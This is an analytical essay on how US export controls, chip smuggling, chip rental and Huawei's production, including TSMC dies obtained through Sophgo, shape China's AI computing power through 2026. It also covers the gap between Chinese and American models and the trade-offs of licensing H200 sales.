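At the end of 2025, China had about 1.1 million H100e of Nvidia chips, of which about 440,000 came in legally and 660,000 were smuggled. On these assumptions, it had between a third and two-fifths of the Nvidia computing power it would have had without the controls. Without smuggling, the controls would have left China 2.2 to 2.9 million H100e short, so smuggling offset about a quarter of the loss. Under the high estimate of 1.6 million H100e smuggled, it offset more than half.

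The result depends heavily on the assumed share:

| China's share of Nvidia's sales without controls | Nvidia chips in China (H100e) | Reduction to the actual 1.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3 million | 67% |
| 20% | 2.6 million | 58% |
| 15% | 2.0 million | 44% |
| 10% | 1.3 million | 17% |
| 8% | 1.1 million | None |

China's share would probably have fallen somewhat even without controls, because American companies increased their spending quickly after 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But without controls, a fall from over 20% to 8% would have been extraordinary for a country with several of the world's largest internet companies. A share of 10% to 20% seems more plausible, which would mean the controls reduced the Nvidia computing power inside China by roughly a sixth to three-fifths.

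Renting chips made up for more of the loss. ChinaTalk's central estimate for rented chips is about 1 million H100e, which would bring the total that Chinese companies could use to 2.8 million. The 20% assumption gives a similar total for Nvidia chips alone. But without controls, China would also have rented some foreign chips and made some of its own, so adding both only to the actual total understates the controls' effect.

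### The position in 2026

China's computing power grew quickly in 2026, but the world's grew faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about 13 million of the 22 million H100e were sold in 2025, and another 33 million would be sold in 2026, bringing the world total to about 55 million by the end of that year.

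For China, the additions in 2026 might look like this:

- Huawei's chips: 880,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI
- Other Chinese chipmakers: 200,000, assuming they match everything they had shipped by early 2026
- Licensed H200s: at most about 100,000, based on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales
- Smuggled chips: 480,000, assuming the same amount as in 2025

These additions would nearly double China's stock, to about 3.5 million H100e, but its share of the world total would fall from 8% to 6%. If smuggling doubled in 2026, the share would be 7%. Beijing could add about one percentage point by letting in the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.

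Epoch AI separately analyzed customs records and domestic production, and estimates that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. It is unclear from the two analyses whether China's share is 6% or 10%, but both estimates are far below the American share.

### What smuggled chips can do

Almost any smuggled server is useful for running models, because one or a few eight-GPU machines can serve many users on their own. Training needs a large cluster, but the cluster for one good model is small compared with China's total. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the main training run for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot has not said how much text it used, so the estimate borrows a figure from another Chinese model. An H100 does about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit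 operations a second, and large training runs might use 30% of that speed:

2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 4.0 million seconds, or 47 days

Ten thousand H100s, or 1.5% of the median estimate for smuggled chips, could finish the run in about seven weeks, or ten weeks if they used only 20% of their speed. The 2,400 H100s that William reportedly sold to an appliance company would need more than six months. Cunningham notes that the final run may be a fifth or less of the computing a developer needs for a new model, since experiments and later training stages take up most of it. A developer would therefore need several times as many chips or more time.

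Networking makes a smuggled cluster less efficient. According to Epoch AI, each GPU in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks can send data to the others in its rack at 900 gigabytes a second, but to GPUs in other racks at only about 100. In an eight-GPU server, the fast connection reaches only seven other chips, and data for any other chip has to cross the slower network. The buyer has to obtain switches and optical cables for that network and find engineers to run it without Nvidia's help. Meta showed that the problem can be solved when it trained Llama 3 on more than 16,000 H100s in eight-GPU servers, but it had Nvidia's support.

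Smuggled Nvidia chips can be cheaper than Huawei's for the same arithmetic speed. At the high end of 2025 gray-market prices, a B200 cost about $61,000, including its share of the server, or $27,000 per H100e. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, will cost about $20,000 and finds that it has half the H100's arithmetic speed, so it would cost $40,000 per H100e before adding the rest of the server. Huawei's chip is cheaper for memory speed, at about $5,000 per terabyte per second, compared with about $7,700 for the smuggled B200. A Chinese company that wants to train a model therefore has a good reason to pay a smuggler, while one that mainly wants to run models may prefer Huawei.

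Latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, is a weak reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use rented foreign chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk cites it. During training the GPUs exchange data mainly with one another, so their distance from Beijing hardly matters. The engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives planned to train a model there. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad, which a reader raised in reply, are probably a bigger obstacle.

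### Huawei and the TSMC dies

Huawei is by far the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. ChinaTalk credits it with about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e that China had produced by early 2026. But some of its output came from evading the controls.

The core of an AI chip is the die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. US rules bar TSMC from making advanced dies for Huawei. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered dies from TSMC. In 2024, a die matching that order turned up in a Huawei AI processor. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and BIS put the company on the Entity List in January 2025. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei.

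Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two, so they would be enough for 1 million chips. ChinaTalk's figures imply that each 910C is worth about 0.77 H100e:

1,000,000 × 0.77 = 770,000 H100e

Some dies will have failed during assembly, and Huawei may not have used all of them by the end of 2025. Still, this breach of the controls may have supplied more computing power than the median estimate for all smuggled Nvidia chips. The usual totals include that computing power under domestic production.

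ChinaTalk estimates that China had acquired 650,000 of the 910Cs, worth about 500,000 H100e. If all of them contained TSMC dies, then almost two-thirds of the computing power in China at the end of 2025 came from breaches of the controls:

(660,000 + 500,000) ÷ 1,810,000 ≈ 64%

This is an upper limit for the median estimate, because reports indicate only that many of the 910C's dies, not all, came from TSMC. The calculation shows that more computing power got past the controls than the smuggling figures include. It also weakens Nvidia's case, because part of the apparent growth in Chinese chipmaking was Taiwanese manufacturing.

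Memory now limits Huawei more than dies do. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies on top of each other. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate for Huawei's production that year is:

| Chip | Units | Memory |
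|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese companies can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The chips with foreign HBM provide about two-fifths of the computing power in the table. Huawei's total of 880,000 H100e is less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million for the same year. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

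Huawei's inability to meet demand seriously weakens the claim that the controls built up the company. A ban on Nvidia chips gives Huawei more customers, but it already has more than it can supply. Selling H200s to China would not take much business from Huawei until it can fill its orders. Beijing would probably have promoted domestic chips even without the controls, as its restrictions on H200 imports suggest.

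Nvidia's argument is more convincing for software and the longer term. Before the controls, Nvidia chips made up about 90% of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so Chinese developers had little reason to use anything else. According to Epoch AI's Huawei report, scarcity now gives them a strong incentive to improve Huawei's software, and their feedback could help Huawei design better chips. If Chinese factories overcome the memory shortage in the 2030s, Huawei will have a much stronger product than it would have had without the controls.

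For now, Huawei's chips are much better for running models than for training them. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascend chips when running models and eight to ten when training a leading model. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160,000 Huawei chips to power AI push* reports that DeepSeek now plans to use at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DTs, mainly to run its models. That many chips would supply about 80,000 H100e and account for half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

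Training on Chinese chips is possible, however. The delivery company Meituan said it had trained a large model, LongCat 2.0, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds this technically plausible and estimates that the final training run took about 33 days. The model is much weaker than the best American ones. Training a model like Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's 950DTs, but about five days on as many GB300s.

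China's largest known data center is also much smaller than the largest in the US. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100e, 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data center in the world. That puts Colossus 2 at nearly 1.2 million H100e, almost twice the median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

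### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers have repeatedly complained of a shortage of computing power. Minutes of a DeepSeek investor meeting, which leaked in July 2026, quote its founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying, "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources." According to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series GPUs. Most of the hardware had arrived in the previous two months. Neither Liang nor the company had confirmed that the minutes were genuine.

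If the figures are right, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 such GPUs when it released its V4 models that April. That is hard to reconcile with Alexandr Wang's claim in January 2025 that the company had 50,000 H100s. Liang may have left out rented chips, though, and would have had an obvious reason to leave out any smuggled ones. Founders who are raising money also tend to tell investors that their main constraint is money. According to the minutes, China invests less capital in AI, which the export controls don't explain.

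Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked the computing power to meet demand, according to *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026). Turning away paying customers loses revenue, so this is better evidence of a shortage than a complaint would be. But American developers have also limited access to popular models when they ran short of chips, so a shortage alone doesn't prove that the controls caused it.

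Chinese companies also adapted by finding ways to run models on fewer or weaker chips, such as processing many requests together, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. They also designed models that use only a small share of their parameters, the numbers that make up a model, for each piece of text. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion at a time. Cunningham concludes that the controls may increasingly affect how these companies design their models more than whether they can build them.

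### Why good models are weak evidence about chips

The best Chinese models are close to the American ones in performance. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long models that anyone can download took to match the scores of earlier closed models. On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. One might expect a much larger gap if the controls had badly hurt Chinese AI.

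The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index of model ability. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily. Liang's reported estimate was 12 to 18 months. All of these estimates compare released models, and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones.

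Even a precise measurement of the capability of China's best model would reveal little about how many chips the country has. The best model depends on the resources of one company, and 10,000 H100s amount to about half a percent of China's computing power. The country could lose most of its chips and still have one developer that could train a model like Kimi K3. The loss would be easier to see in how many people Chinese companies could serve, how many experiments they could run and how many companies could compete.

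Chinese companies could also train good models on chips outside China or on smuggled ones. The traces of Blackwell chips in recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies are consistent with either. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. This takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities independently. American companies have accused Chinese ones of doing this.

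Amazon has far more computing power than Moonshot, but its Ergo, the best downloadable American model, was 177 days behind in Raschka's ranking, nearly twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Skill, strategy and the decision to release a model matter as well as chips.

Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, found it "surprising" that the American companies' advantage in computing power had not widened their lead, according to a summary of *My bets on open models, mid-2026*. Lambert thinks Chinese developers are very good at keeping up on established tests, and that closed models are more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. The narrow gap is also consistent with Chinese companies having more chips than outsiders think.

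### Opacity and legal sales

The controls also made China's computing power harder to measure. Opacity here means not knowing who holds how many chips and where. ChinaTalk's estimates show how much it varies between sources of supply:

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.4 |
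| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 2 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 7 |
| Rented chips | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 3 |

Even the last range may be too narrow. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100e. A second ChinaTalk analysis estimated the total from the computing power that China's models seem to need and also got about 2.8 million, but its author admitted that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing power as lower bounds, partly because of the "broader opacity" of the data.

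If US officials don't know whether smugglers brought in 300,000 or 1.6 million H100e, they can't tell whether a new rule worked or how much computing power a military laboratory could obtain. ChinaTalk argues that the US government needs a credible estimate to judge its own policy.

Legal sales would provide part of that information. A license application lists the product, quantity and buyer, but not where the chips are a year later or who is using them. A licensed buyer could resell the chips, as may have happened with the two H200s at Northwestern Polytechnical University. Licensing would also provide no information about the chips that smugglers have already delivered.

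The Commerce Department had approved 879,000 chips by May 2026. If most were H200s, they would supply at least 879,000 H100e. Delivering all of them would raise computing power in China by nearly half from its level at the end of 2025. Companies had asked for 3.4 million chips, which would almost triple that level.

Supporters of legal sales can reply that some of these chips would replace smuggled ones. There is some evidence for this, since legal chips such as the H800 seem to have reduced demand for smuggled ones. In the best case, 879,000 licensed chips would eliminate a year of smuggling at the 2025 level:

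879,000 − 480,000 ≈ 400,000 H100e added

Even then, Washington would be giving China about 400,000 H100e in exchange for better records. The real figure would probably be higher, because smugglers can offer Blackwell chips, which would still be banned. That is a bad trade if the goal is to limit China's computing power. It looks better to someone who thinks Chinese companies will get the chips anyway, or who values Nvidia's revenue and its hold on Chinese developers.

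The United States can learn more about China's computing power without selling it more chips. ChinaTalk recommends that cloud companies report their Chinese customers, and location checks could show which exported chips are still where they should be. Neither measure would reveal much about chips already in China.

Tom's Hardware reports that US rules require Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Chinese officials have told technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. A company can't follow both instructions, so even if Washington approved every application, it would still learn little about where China's computing power is.
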